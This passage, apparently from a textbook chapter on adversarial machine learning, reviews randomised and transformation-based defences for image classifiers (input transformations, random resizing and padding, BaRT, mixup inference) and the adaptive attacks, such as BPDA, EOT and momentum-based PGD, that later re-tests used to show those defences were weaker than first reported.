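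To remove that advantage, the researchers trained a new ResNet-50 on images processed by each of the other transformations, then tested the new networks on the same adversarial examples. This was a black-box test because the attacker now lacked the defender's weights as well. Quilting withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even when the ℓ2 norm of the change was nearly 8% of the image's. In both experiments they set K to 1, so the defender always used the closest patch, and quilting's success in the black-box test did not come from randomness.

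Their best black-box result came from combining defences. They gave half the weight to the prediction from quilting and split the other half among ten total variation reconstructions. They also averaged over ten random crops and used a different network, Inception-v4. At a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.06, this combination scored 70.4–71.5% against the four attacks, and 75.1% on clean images. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, it scored 65.3–67.1% against the attacks.

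It is unclear how much of this the transformations contributed. The attacker built the examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and relied on them transferring to a different network. Transfer alone can be a weak attack, as it was against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The table of ensemble results does not include the same networks without transformations, so readers cannot separate the effect of the defence from the weakness of the attack.

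The gray-box experiment was harder for the defences because the attacker had the retrained network and built new adversarial examples on it, though still without applying the transformation. Colour reduction and JPEG compression gave little protection here. Guo and colleagues compared the other three transformations with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples built against several other networks. The table gives accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.06.

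| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Ten-step version | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Combining all three transformations raised accuracy under DeepFool to 51.51%, against 1.84% for ensemble adversarial training. But an attacker who has an adversarially trained network's weights knows the whole defence, whereas the attacker facing cropping or quilting knew the weights but not the transformation. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this difference favoured their defences.

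The comparison also disadvantaged ensemble adversarial training. The model used had been trained on one-step attacks, and Athalye and colleagues left the method out of their white-box study because its designers had argued only for its black-box security. The 1.84% therefore reflects a failure on a test that its designers had not said it would pass.

The column for total variation minimisation shows a familiar warning sign of weak attacks. The one-step attack did the most damage, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is usually much stronger, did the least. The iterative attacks used the gradient of the network alone, so their extra steps could refine details that the reconstruction then removed.

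### Kerckhoffs' principle without the experiment

Guo and colleagues criticised defences that make strong assumptions about the attacker, because an attacker who knows those assumptions can change the attack. They invoked Kerckhoffs' principle and set out to develop defences that remain effective when the attacker has information about the defence strategy. But the attacker does not use the transformation in any of their experiments. They once describe their gray-box results as showing robustness "in the white-box setting", although the attacker had no access to the transformation. Wiyatno and colleagues also noted that these defences had not been tested against an attacker who could adapt to them.

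They argued for white-box security rather than testing it. They expected a median filter to be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Total variation minimisation, however, involves a complicated optimisation over a random set of pixels. Quilting involves a discrete choice among patches, and they thought its cutting step would be difficult to approximate with a differentiable function. They also argued that randomness would force the attacker to find one perturbation that works across the distribution of possible outputs, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single image.

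The last point is correct, but the only way to measure how much harder is to run an attack. The argument about differentiability depends on an attacker needing a good approximation to the transformation's derivative, but BPDA often works with a crude one.

Guo and colleagues also criticised adversarial training because the resulting network is differentiable and therefore open to standard attacks. This is an advantage when measuring robustness, because the attacks have a usable gradient to follow and researchers can put more trust in the network's measured accuracy under attack. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

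### Random resizing and padding

The defence by Xie and colleagues is simpler, and works with an existing network without retraining. It takes a 299 × 299 image, enlarges it to r × r, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330, and places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame filled with zeros. An image of size r fits into the frame in (332 − r)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

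33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

They tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet images that all of their networks classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defence was 100%. With the defence it was between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. These figures are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, whose test images included some that the undefended network misclassified.

Xie and colleagues considered three attackers. The first did not know about the defence and attacked the original network. The second knew about it and attacked the network with one fixed pattern, with the original image in the centre of the frame. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five image sizes placed in the corners and centre of the frame. (The largest size fills the frame, so it has only one position.) Because the third attack took much more computation, they ran it on 500 images.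 In every case the defender drew new random patterns at test time.

The table shows accuracy for Inception-v3, an ordinary network, and for Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training. Both used the random layers.

| Network and attack | Unaware of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, fast gradient sign at 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception-v3, DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
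| Inception-v3, Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained, fast gradient sign at 10/255 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Adversarially trained, Carlini–Wagner | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

Again, the one-step attack did far more damage to the ordinary network than the iterative ones. Xie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because iterative attacks fit the perturbation so closely to the target network that it stops working after a small change. DeepFool is especially prone to this because it looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Its examples end up only just across the boundary, so a slight shift of the image can bring them back. When the defender enlarged images from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331, with no randomness, Inception-v3 kept 99.4% accuracy under DeepFool and 97.8% under the Carlini–Wagner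 attack.

Transformations that moved the image defended better than other kinds. Against a Carlini–Wagner attack by an attacker unaware of the defence, Inception-v3 had 34.5% accuracy with random brightness changes and 96.9% with resizing and padding. This fits the view of Guo and colleagues that the effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on its exact position.

The results for 21 patterns show that a better-informed attacker does better, but that this attacker was still poorly informed. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns, but accuracy on newly drawn patterns was 62.9%. The perturbations were optimised only for the chosen patterns, so there was no reason to expect them to work on others. The obvious next step was to use more patterns, or different ones at each iteration of the attack.

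Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible". They wrote that fooling so many at once would take an extremely long time and that the attack might not even converge. For a 2017 contest, they combined the random layers with the adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) records that their entry came second in the defence track, against attacks that had not been designed around this particular defence.

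### The white-box re-tests

Athalye and colleagues ran white-box attacks on both defences and matched each attack to the obstacle that the transformation presented.

| Transformation | Random | Blocks the gradient | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | No | EOT |
| 3-bit colour | No | Yes | BPDA |
| JPEG compression | No | Yes | BPDA |
| Total variation minimisation | Yes | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
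| Quilting | Yes | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
| Resizing and padding | Yes | No | EOT |

The attack on colour reduction and JPEG compression used the identity function in the backward pass. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the attack on the two reconstruction methods did too. The attacker therefore never has to differentiate the optimisation in total variation minimisation or the patch search in quilting.

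Quilting is the most surprising case, because none of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier. But changing a region of the image changes which patches in the database are its nearest neighbours, so a suitable perturbation can make the defence assemble clean patches into an image that the classifier mislabels.

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original results on an Inception-v3 classifier, where the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% at a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.01. Their own attack then reduced accuracy to 0% at the same distance, which was the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the distance used in the gray-box comparison. The attack was targeted and produced the chosen wrong label every time.

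Their paper gives the root-mean-square size of this change as 0.005 in the table and 0.05 in the text. The smaller value must be right. Pixel values in a typical photograph have a root-mean-square of roughly 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a normalised distance of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.005, or slightly more than one level out of 255.

They attacked each transformation separately and did not report a result for the combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting that had done best in the original paper. They cited earlier research which found that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. The combination would therefore probably have failed too, but this is weaker evidence than a direct attack.

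Athalye and colleagues judged that the original attack on resizing and padding had overfitted to its 21 patterns, so they drew new patterns throughout their own attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, they reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.0%, again with a targeted success rate of 100%. They compared this with 32.8%, the network's lowest accuracy in the original evaluation. That figure came from a one-step attack with a slightly larger budget of 10/255, or about 0.039.

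They also made the attacker's task harder than necessary. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label on all ten random draws, and otherwise counted the image as correctly classified. An adversarial example that fools the classifier on 90% of draws would pass this test only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). They tested 1,000 images, so an accuracy of 0.0% means that the classifier never gave the right label in 10,000 draws.

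Attackers needed only a random sample of the 12,528 patterns, not the attack on all of them that Xie and colleagues had called impossible. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) later reached 100% success using one random pattern at each of 200 steps, which is fewer than 2% of the patterns for any image.

After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues added a footnote saying that quilting may be a stronger defence against an attacker who does not know exactly how it is done. For example, a defender might keep the patch database secret and replace it from time to time, since drawing another million patches is easy. But an attacker could draw a substitute database from the same public training images, and the footnote gives no evidence on whether a perturbation fitted to one database would work against another.

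## A barrage of random transforms: BaRT

The attacks that broke Guo and colleagues' defences dealt with one transformation at a time. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, accepted that any single transformation is easy to defeat and tried to build a strong defence, BaRT, by combining many of them at random. They reported that its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was up to 24 times that of earlier work. Unlike the teams behind random cropping and random padding, they tested their defence against an attacker who knew how all of it worked, but a re-test in 2022 found that their attack had been much too weak.

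### Ten groups of transforms

BaRT has 25 transforms, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists in ten groups.

| Group | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Colour precision reduction | Rounds colours to fewer levels |
| JPEG noise | Compresses the image at a random quality |
| Swirl | Twists the pixels around a point |
| Noise injection | Adds random noise to the pixels |
| FFT perturbation | Splits the image into frequencies and drops some of them |
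| Zoom | Enlarges a random part of the image |
| Colour space | Adds noise in another colour system, then converts back |
| Contrast | Stretches or evens out the brightness |
| Greyscale | Mixes the colour channels towards grey |
| Denoising | Blurs or smooths the image |

To process an image x, the defender picks k of the n transforms at random, puts them in a random order π, draws a random strength for each and applies them one after another. The network f then computes

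f(t_π(1)(t_π(2)(… t_π(k)(x) …)))

Choosing k of n transforms in order gives n!/(n − k)! possible sequences. With 25 transforms and k = 5, that is 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 6,375,600, and with k = 10 it is about 12 trillion. These counts exclude the transforms' random strengths. By comparison, random resizing and padding had 12,528 patterns.

Carlini and colleagues warned that a large number of possible draws gives little protection by itself, but BaRT's draws also differ much more than two positions of the same picture in a frame do. One draw may leave the image grey and swirled, and the next may leave it enlarged, noisy and heavily compressed, so a perturbation that helps the attacker on the first may do nothing on the second.

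An ordinary network would classify such pictures poorly, so the defender trains the network on transformed images too. At test time, the defender classifies several independently transformed copies of the image and takes a majority vote among the predicted labels.

### The original results

The team's NVIDIA blog post, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives these ImageNet results. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

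| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78% | 94% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

The 24-fold gain is 36% divided by 1.5%. The ratio is high in large part because the baseline is so low. A baseline of 3% would have halved it, and the top-5 gain over the same network is only about tenfold. BaRT also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

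The BaRT team attacked their defence with PGD combined with EOT and BPDA. For the backward pass, they trained neural networks to imitate the transforms. Each network received the image, the coordinates of every pixel and the transform's random parameters, so that it could copy a particular draw and not just the average effect. The team averaged gradients across up to 40 draws. They confirmed that the attack always defeated any single transform, but their targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transforms at once.

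NVIDIA also counts the computing time an attacker needs in BaRT's favour. Transforming an image took a few hundred milliseconds, but running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, the company's machine-learning server. The post compares this to cryptography, where a defender may be content to make an attack take too much computation to be practical. But the computing time was for one particular attack, and a faster or better one would change it.

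The paper also reported that BaRT stayed effective up to ε = 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which lets the attacker change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range. This result looks less reassuring in hindsight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats it as a strength that accuracy did not drop much as the budget grew, but Athalye and colleagues had listed something very similar as a warning sign of a failed attack.

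### The rebuilt defence

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested this attack in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Raff and colleagues helped with implementation details but could not release the official code or trained weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because they lacked the resources for thorough experiments on all 1,000 classes.

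Their version used a ResNet-50 trained on transformed images and applied ten transforms to each image. They left out a few of the original transforms, including one with a patented algorithm and one that was too slow. They then ran PGD with EOT for 40 steps at a budget of 16/255, and changed only how the attacker computed each transform's gradient.

| Gradient used for the transforms | Nearly all transforms | Differentiable transforms only |
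|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained BPDA networks for most transforms | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function for all | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, BPDA networks elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.06% |

Using the trained networks, the computationally demanding part of the original attack, worked less well than ignoring the transforms. Using exact gradients worked better than either. These results are averages over ten runs on 1,000 images, with confidence intervals of about a quarter of a point, so the differences are not due to chance.

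Non-differentiable transforms seem to have contributed almost nothing. When the attacker used the best available gradients, accuracy was 25.24% with these transforms and 26.06% without them. The large gap is in the right-hand column, where the attacker replaced available derivatives with poor approximations, which weakened the attack by 39 points.

### Why the imitations failed

Raff and colleagues' BPDA networks had five convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters and one with a 3 × 3 filter. Each 5 × 5 filter looks two pixels to either side, and the 3 × 3 filter looks one, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to

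5 × 2 + 1 = 11

places away. The images were 224 pixels wide. Suppose the defender crops the bottom-right 180 × 180 pixels and enlarges them to fill the frame. The top-left pixel of the result comes from 44 pixels away in both directions, which is out of the network's reach. Only in the last quarter of the width and the last quarter of the height is the shift 11 pixels or less, so the network can imitate the crop correctly on about a sixteenth of the picture. Elsewhere it sends the gradient back to the wrong pixels.

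Sitawarin and colleagues suggest three further causes. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. The networks' remaining error may also have been too large. All of them reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 that allows a typical error of almost 0.1, which is larger than the attacker's whole budget of 0.063. Finally, the networks were trained on unaltered photographs, but during the attack most of them received images that other transforms had already changed.

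The last cause is the length of the chain. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all ten transforms, so one bad approximation can spoil the result. If, for a single pixel, each of the ten approximate derivatives has the right sign 90% of the time, independently of the others, their product has the right sign only about 55% of the time, (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, which is little better than chance. The identity function approximates crops just as badly, but it passes the classifier's gradient back undistorted, which may be why it did better.

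A network whose output pixels each depend only on inputs at most 11 pixels away approximates a crop poorly, so this failure does not show that BPDA fails in general. Yao and colleagues had found something similar with JPEG compression, where the identity function worked better than trained approximations.

Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that random defences should use only differentiable transforms, so that others can test them properly. Guo and colleagues had recommended non-differentiable ones, which would make sense if blocking the gradient protected the classifier, but the table above suggests that it mostly obstructs the evaluation.

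### Building the strongest version

A defence that fails might only have had badly chosen settings, and Raff and colleagues had not justified theirs. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried to find the best random-transform defence they could before attacking it further. They assembled 33 types of transform, many of them from BaRT, and made them all differentiable. For rounding, which JPEG compression and colour reduction both need, they substituted

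round(x) + (x − round(x))³

At x = 2.3 this gives 2 + 0.3³ = 2.027 instead of 2, with a slope of 0.27 instead of zero. The defender runs this smooth version too, so the attacker's gradient is exact, unlike in BPDA.

Each transform has a strength and a probability of being applied. These settings were tuned with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the result and uses it to choose which to try next. Each trial required training and attacking a network, which could take almost an hour, and a full search took about two days on two graphics processors. The final Imagenette defence drew 14 transforms from a pool of 18 types. It averaged the network's class probabilities over 20 transformed copies of each image, which gave better clean accuracy than a majority vote.

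Clean accuracy was 89.04%, and ordinary EOT reduced it only to 70.79%, which would have been an outstanding result for a defence in 2018. But the search evaluated each candidate with an attack of only 100 steps, so it may have favoured settings that slow attacks down as well as settings that make the classifier robust.

### Noisy gradients

EOT only estimates the gradient of the expected loss. If σ measures the spread of its estimates, then after T steps the error of stochastic gradient methods is of the order of

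1/T + σ/√T

The second term is the effect of noise. To halve it, an attacker must either take four times as many steps or halve σ. The formula is only a guide because it assumes a smooth, convex problem, which attacking a neural network is not. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore measured the variance for each attack and found that the strongest attacks had the lowest variance.

They measured the variance on the signs of the gradients, since PGD uses only those. A sign is +1 or −1, so its variance would be 1 if both were equally likely. For ordinary EOT on the tuned defence, the variance was 0.97. If all pixels behaved alike, the sign from a single draw would match the more common sign about 59% of the time, and a majority vote among ten draws would match it about 70% of the time. Most of each step then cancels out over the attack.

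A change that takes little computation lowered the variance to 0.94. Ordinary EOT draws a new selection and order of transforms for every sample, but the attacker can use one selection and order for all the samples in a step and vary only the strengths. This biases each step towards one sequence but makes the samples more consistent. The change reduced accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%, and all the improved attacks below include it.

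### The stronger attack

The first of the three main improvements is the loss. EOT normally computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the results. The new attack averages the logits over the draws first, F = 𝔼[f(t(x))], and then maximises the margin by which the best wrong class beats the true class y:

max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ − F_y

A two-class example shows why this helps. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap between the two logits has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. Suppose an attacker has ten draws, and p is 0.99 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth. The nine draws that are still classified correctly contribute 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the total gradient, and the one that is already misclassified contributes 0.9. The average gradient therefore depends mostly on a single draw and changes a lot when the attacker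 samples again, whereas the margin loss gives every draw equal weight.

The second improvement treats the defence as an enormous ensemble of networks that share their weights but see different transforms. The attacker works on a few members and needs the perturbation to transfer to the rest, so techniques for black-box transfer attacks might help. Sitawarin and colleagues tried four, and the only one that helped at every setting changes how gradients pass through a residual network. Such a network adds each block's output r(z) to its input z through a skip connection, so the block's derivative is 1 + r′(z). The technique replaces this with 1 + 0.5r′(z) to give the skip connection more weight. Gradients that take this route are thought to carry simpler visual information, which different networks share.

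The table shows accuracy on the tuned defence with ten draws per step, before the third improvement.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EOT | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy on averaged probabilities | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
| Margin of averaged logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |
| The same, with weighted skip connections | 80.10% | 63.75% | 51.68% |

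Ordinary EOT seems to have converged, since increasing the steps from 200 to 800 improved it by less than two points. An evaluator who followed the usual advice to add steps until the result stops changing might therefore have reported about 70% in good faith. At 50 steps, the attacks hardly differ.

The third improvement is momentum. The attacker keeps a running sum v of past gradient signs and moves the image along that sum:

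v ← μv + sign(gradient)

With μ = 0.9, the weights on past steps add up to 10, so each move draws on roughly the last ten steps and their hundred samples without computing extra gradients. A larger μ averages over more steps but reacts more slowly, and the best value varied between defences. Aggregated momentum avoids this choice by keeping several sums with different values of μ and moving along their average. Six sums worked well, and any number from four upwards gave about the same result.

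Accuracy on Imagenette fell to 6.34% with all three improvements, to 23% with aggregated momentum alone, and to 51% with the new loss and weighted skip connections but no momentum, so averaging over time contributed the most. The attack's results began to level off only after more than a thousand steps. In slides for a conference talk, Sitawarin and colleagues advise running at least a few thousand steps against such defences. The original BaRT evaluation used more draws per step to counter the randomness, but taking many steps and averaging over a long run of them mattered more.

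### Why AutoAttack failed

AutoAttack did much worse than ordinary EOT, even with gradients averaged over ten draws.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| The new attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

To save time, AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the classifier mislabels it. This is sensible for a deterministic classifier, which will repeat the mistake, but a random defence may have made it by chance. If the defence mislabels an image one time in ten, an attack that checks 20 times has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. It then stops and returns an image that the defence will label correctly nine times out of ten.

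Sitawarin and colleagues also tried the count most favourable to AutoAttack, in which an image is lost if the defence mislabels it even once during the attack. Accuracy was still 77.34%. AutoAttack's mode for randomised defences was weaker than its standard mode, leaving accuracy at 88.62% under the usual count, less than half a percentage point below clean accuracy. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore almost no evidence that a heavily randomised defence is robust.

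On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the new attack gained only four points over ordinary EOT, and the defence kept 29.91% accuracy. This may reflect real robustness or the limit of this attack, but it is less than adversarial training achieves.

### Adding adversarial training

If random transforms and adversarial training protect against different things, a defender might gain from using both. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their tuned defence on adversarial examples from the new attack. They compared it with deterministic networks trained with either Mądry and colleagues' method or TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

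| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transforms | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transforms and adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

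Combining adversarial training with random transforms barely helped on Imagenette. The training attack ran for 50 steps, five times the usual number, but the earlier table shows that 50 steps achieve very little against this defence. The network therefore trained on weak adversarial examples and remained vulnerable to strong ones. Training with a thousand steps might work, but it required too much compute to try. On CIFAR-10 the combination gained 11 points but still did worse than adversarial training alone.

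These results reverse the original comparison. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate as adversarial training under attack, but on Imagenette a version of BaRT tuned for robustness had about a sixth of the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method. TRADES is the fairest comparison, because its clean accuracy was within two points of the tuned BaRT's and its robust accuracy was five times as high.

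### How much the re-test proves

The re-test did not use the original networks, so it cannot show what accuracy they would have kept. Its budget of 16/255 helped the attacker, since it is four times the usual one for ImageNet, although Raff and colleagues had claimed effectiveness at 32/255. Using ten classes instead of 1,000 probably helped the defender, because it left the attacker far fewer wrong labels to aim for.

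A more serious gap is that the 6.34% figure is for the tuned, differentiable defence. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the fuller reconstruction, which includes non-differentiable transforms, only with the 40-step attack, which left 25.24% accuracy. That short attack barely lowered the tuned version's accuracy, so the reconstruction's true figure is probably much lower than 25.24%, but they did not measure it.

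Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. They called BaRT one of the few defences that had kept some robustness against attacks designed for it, and pointed out that the Berkeley attack requires differentiable transforms, which the original defence did not. As evidence they cited the 29% on CIFAR-10, but that number comes from the tuned version rather than BaRT itself, and they did not mention the 6.34% on Imagenette.

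They also ran their own attack, which combines momentum with EOT and works on non-differentiable transforms. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, they found:

| Transforms per image | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.40% | 3.40% |
| 5 | 95.30% | 15.00% |
| 10 | 92.50% | 43.50% |

The attack behind the seemingly impressive last row was short, with ten steps and ten draws per step. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction, which noisy gradients make unlikely. Another table in the same paper gives a lower figure for ten transforms, 23.2%. Accuracy also rises steeply with the number of transforms, as it would if the extra transforms mainly made the gradients noisier. The paper's best adversarially trained network kept 52.00%, but its clean accuracy was only 81.89%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs,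 Rathbun and colleagues found that BaRT with five transforms kept 11%, still the best of the single defences they tried there.

Opinion remained divided after that. In 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* described BaRT as among the state-of-the-art defences and credited this to its large amount of randomness, but relied on the original evaluation. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, had included BaRT in a study of attackers without access to the weights, a threat that most defence papers of the time neglected.

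*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, re-tested BaRT more recently on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. It reports that BaRT's accuracy falls close to zero under adaptive PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255, a quarter of the Imagenette budget. Its other results make the comparison hard to trust. In a second table, BaRT's clean accuracy is only 38% to 61%, compared with 65% in the original paper, so the reconstruction may have been poor. AutoAttack is also the strongest attack in that table, leaving 6% to 13% accuracy, whereas PGD leaves 23% to 30%, the opposite of the Berkeley ranking. Counting an image as lost after a single error could produce this pattern, especially with a defence that mislabels about half of all clean images.

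## Mixing the input with other images: mixup inference

Mixup inference, a defence from 2019, blends the submitted image with pictures of other things. Like BaRT, it needs a network trained on altered images. A suitable training method, mixup, already existed. It trains a classifier on blended images to improve its ordinary accuracy.

### Mixup training

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed drawing two training images xᵢ and xⱼ at random and training the network on a weighted average of both the images and their labels:

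x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label y is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. If xᵢ is a cat, xⱼ is a dog and λ is 0.7, the network should give "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. λ varies during training, with its values drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Mixup training encourages the network's output to change linearly between one training image and another. On CIFAR-10, it reduced one large network's error on clean images from 3.8% to 2.7%.

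Mixup did much less against adversarial examples. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised accuracy under a one-step white-box attack from 9.3% to 24.8%, which Zhang and colleagues described as 2.7 times more robust. Under a ten-step attack, accuracy was 0.1% without mixup and 0.4% with it. The true class remained among the five highest-scoring classes for 6.6% of images without mixup and 4.2% with it.

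### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, combined mixup with adversarial training. At each update, the trainer:

1. blends a batch of clean images and computes the loss;
2. attacks the same clean images with seven steps of PGD;
3. blends the resulting adversarial examples with each other and computes the loss again;
4. updates the network using the average of the two losses.

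They aimed to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They suggested that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and that blending creates the extra examples. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | One step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
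| Mixup | 96.8% | 67.4% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.7% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 93.6% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 45.1% |

Mixup alone did better than adversarial training under the one-step attack but almost completely failed under the 20-step attack. Combining the two kept the robust accuracy of adversarial training and recovered about six points of clean accuracy.

Lamb and colleagues concluded that robustness was unchanged, but some of their other results show a small loss. Under 20 steps of PGD on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same architecture kept 46.5% accuracy with adversarial training and 41.6% with the mixup version of their method. Their method was slightly ahead under seven steps, so the loss appeared only under the longer attack. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a budget of 10/255, accuracy was 25.3% for adversarial training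 and 21.5% for their method.

These losses are small enough for the method to count as real adversarial training. White-box attacks on it were always stronger than transferred attacks, and a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero.

### Blending at test time

A network trained with mixup normally classifies an unblended image in the ordinary way. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, argued that this wastes the linear behaviour the network has learned, and proposed blending at test time as well. To classify an image x, the defender:

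1. samples a clean image s from a stored collection;
2. forms the blend λx + (1 − λ)s, with λ fixed in advance;
3. runs the network on the blend;
4. repeats this 30 times with new samples and averages the output probabilities.

Pang and colleagues credited the defence with two effects, which follow from writing the submitted image as x = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the clean image:

λ(x₀ + δ) + (1 − λ)s = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)s] + λδ

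The bracket contains the blend the defender would have made from the clean image. Blending reduces the perturbation from δ to λδ, an effect called perturbation shrinkage. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel from 120 to 128, and the same pixel in the sampled image is 40. At λ = 0.5 the blended value is 84 instead of 80, so the attacker's change falls from 8 levels to 4.

They call the other effect input transfer. The attacker fitted δ to the network's behaviour near x₀, but after mixing, δ is on top of a different picture, where it may have little effect. Random cropping is also meant to make the perturbation less effective, but it moves the perturbation and leaves the picture's contents alone.

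To predict the result, they modelled the network's output as the sum of two parts:

F(x₀ + δ) = H(x₀) + G(δ; x₀)

H is linear across the whole space of images and, ideally, gives the true class a probability of 1. G is the shift that the perturbation causes, and it depends on the image to which the attacker adds it. For a blended image the output becomes

λH(x₀) + (1 − λ)H(s) + G(λδ; λx₀ + (1 − λ)s)

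If the model holds, the defender knows what s contributes, and the defence works whenever the new value of G is small enough.

Shrinking the perturbation helps less than the pixel example suggests, because blending shrinks the original picture by the same factor. At λ = 0.5 the perturbation is half as large, but x₀ also gives the true class half as much support. If G were also linear and the same everywhere, it would shrink in exact proportion to H(x₀) and the attacker would lose no advantage. The defence therefore needs a network that is close to linear over the long distances between images but strongly non-linear over the short distances an attacker can cover.

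### How linear is a mixup network?

Mixup training encourages linear behaviour but does not guarantee it. *mixup* reports that, when given blends of two images, a mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither. This is evidence of more regular behaviour, but it is far from showing that the network behaves linearly.

Even a network that predicted the proportions of every training blend exactly would have a loss above zero, because the labels are themselves mixtures. For ten equally common classes and α = 1, the lowest possible average loss is 0.45. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that a network is near a true optimum only if its loss approaches this minimum. Pang and colleagues suggested longer training to make the network more linear, but, as the 2023 paper's title indicates, training too long with mixup can make the network worse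 on new images.

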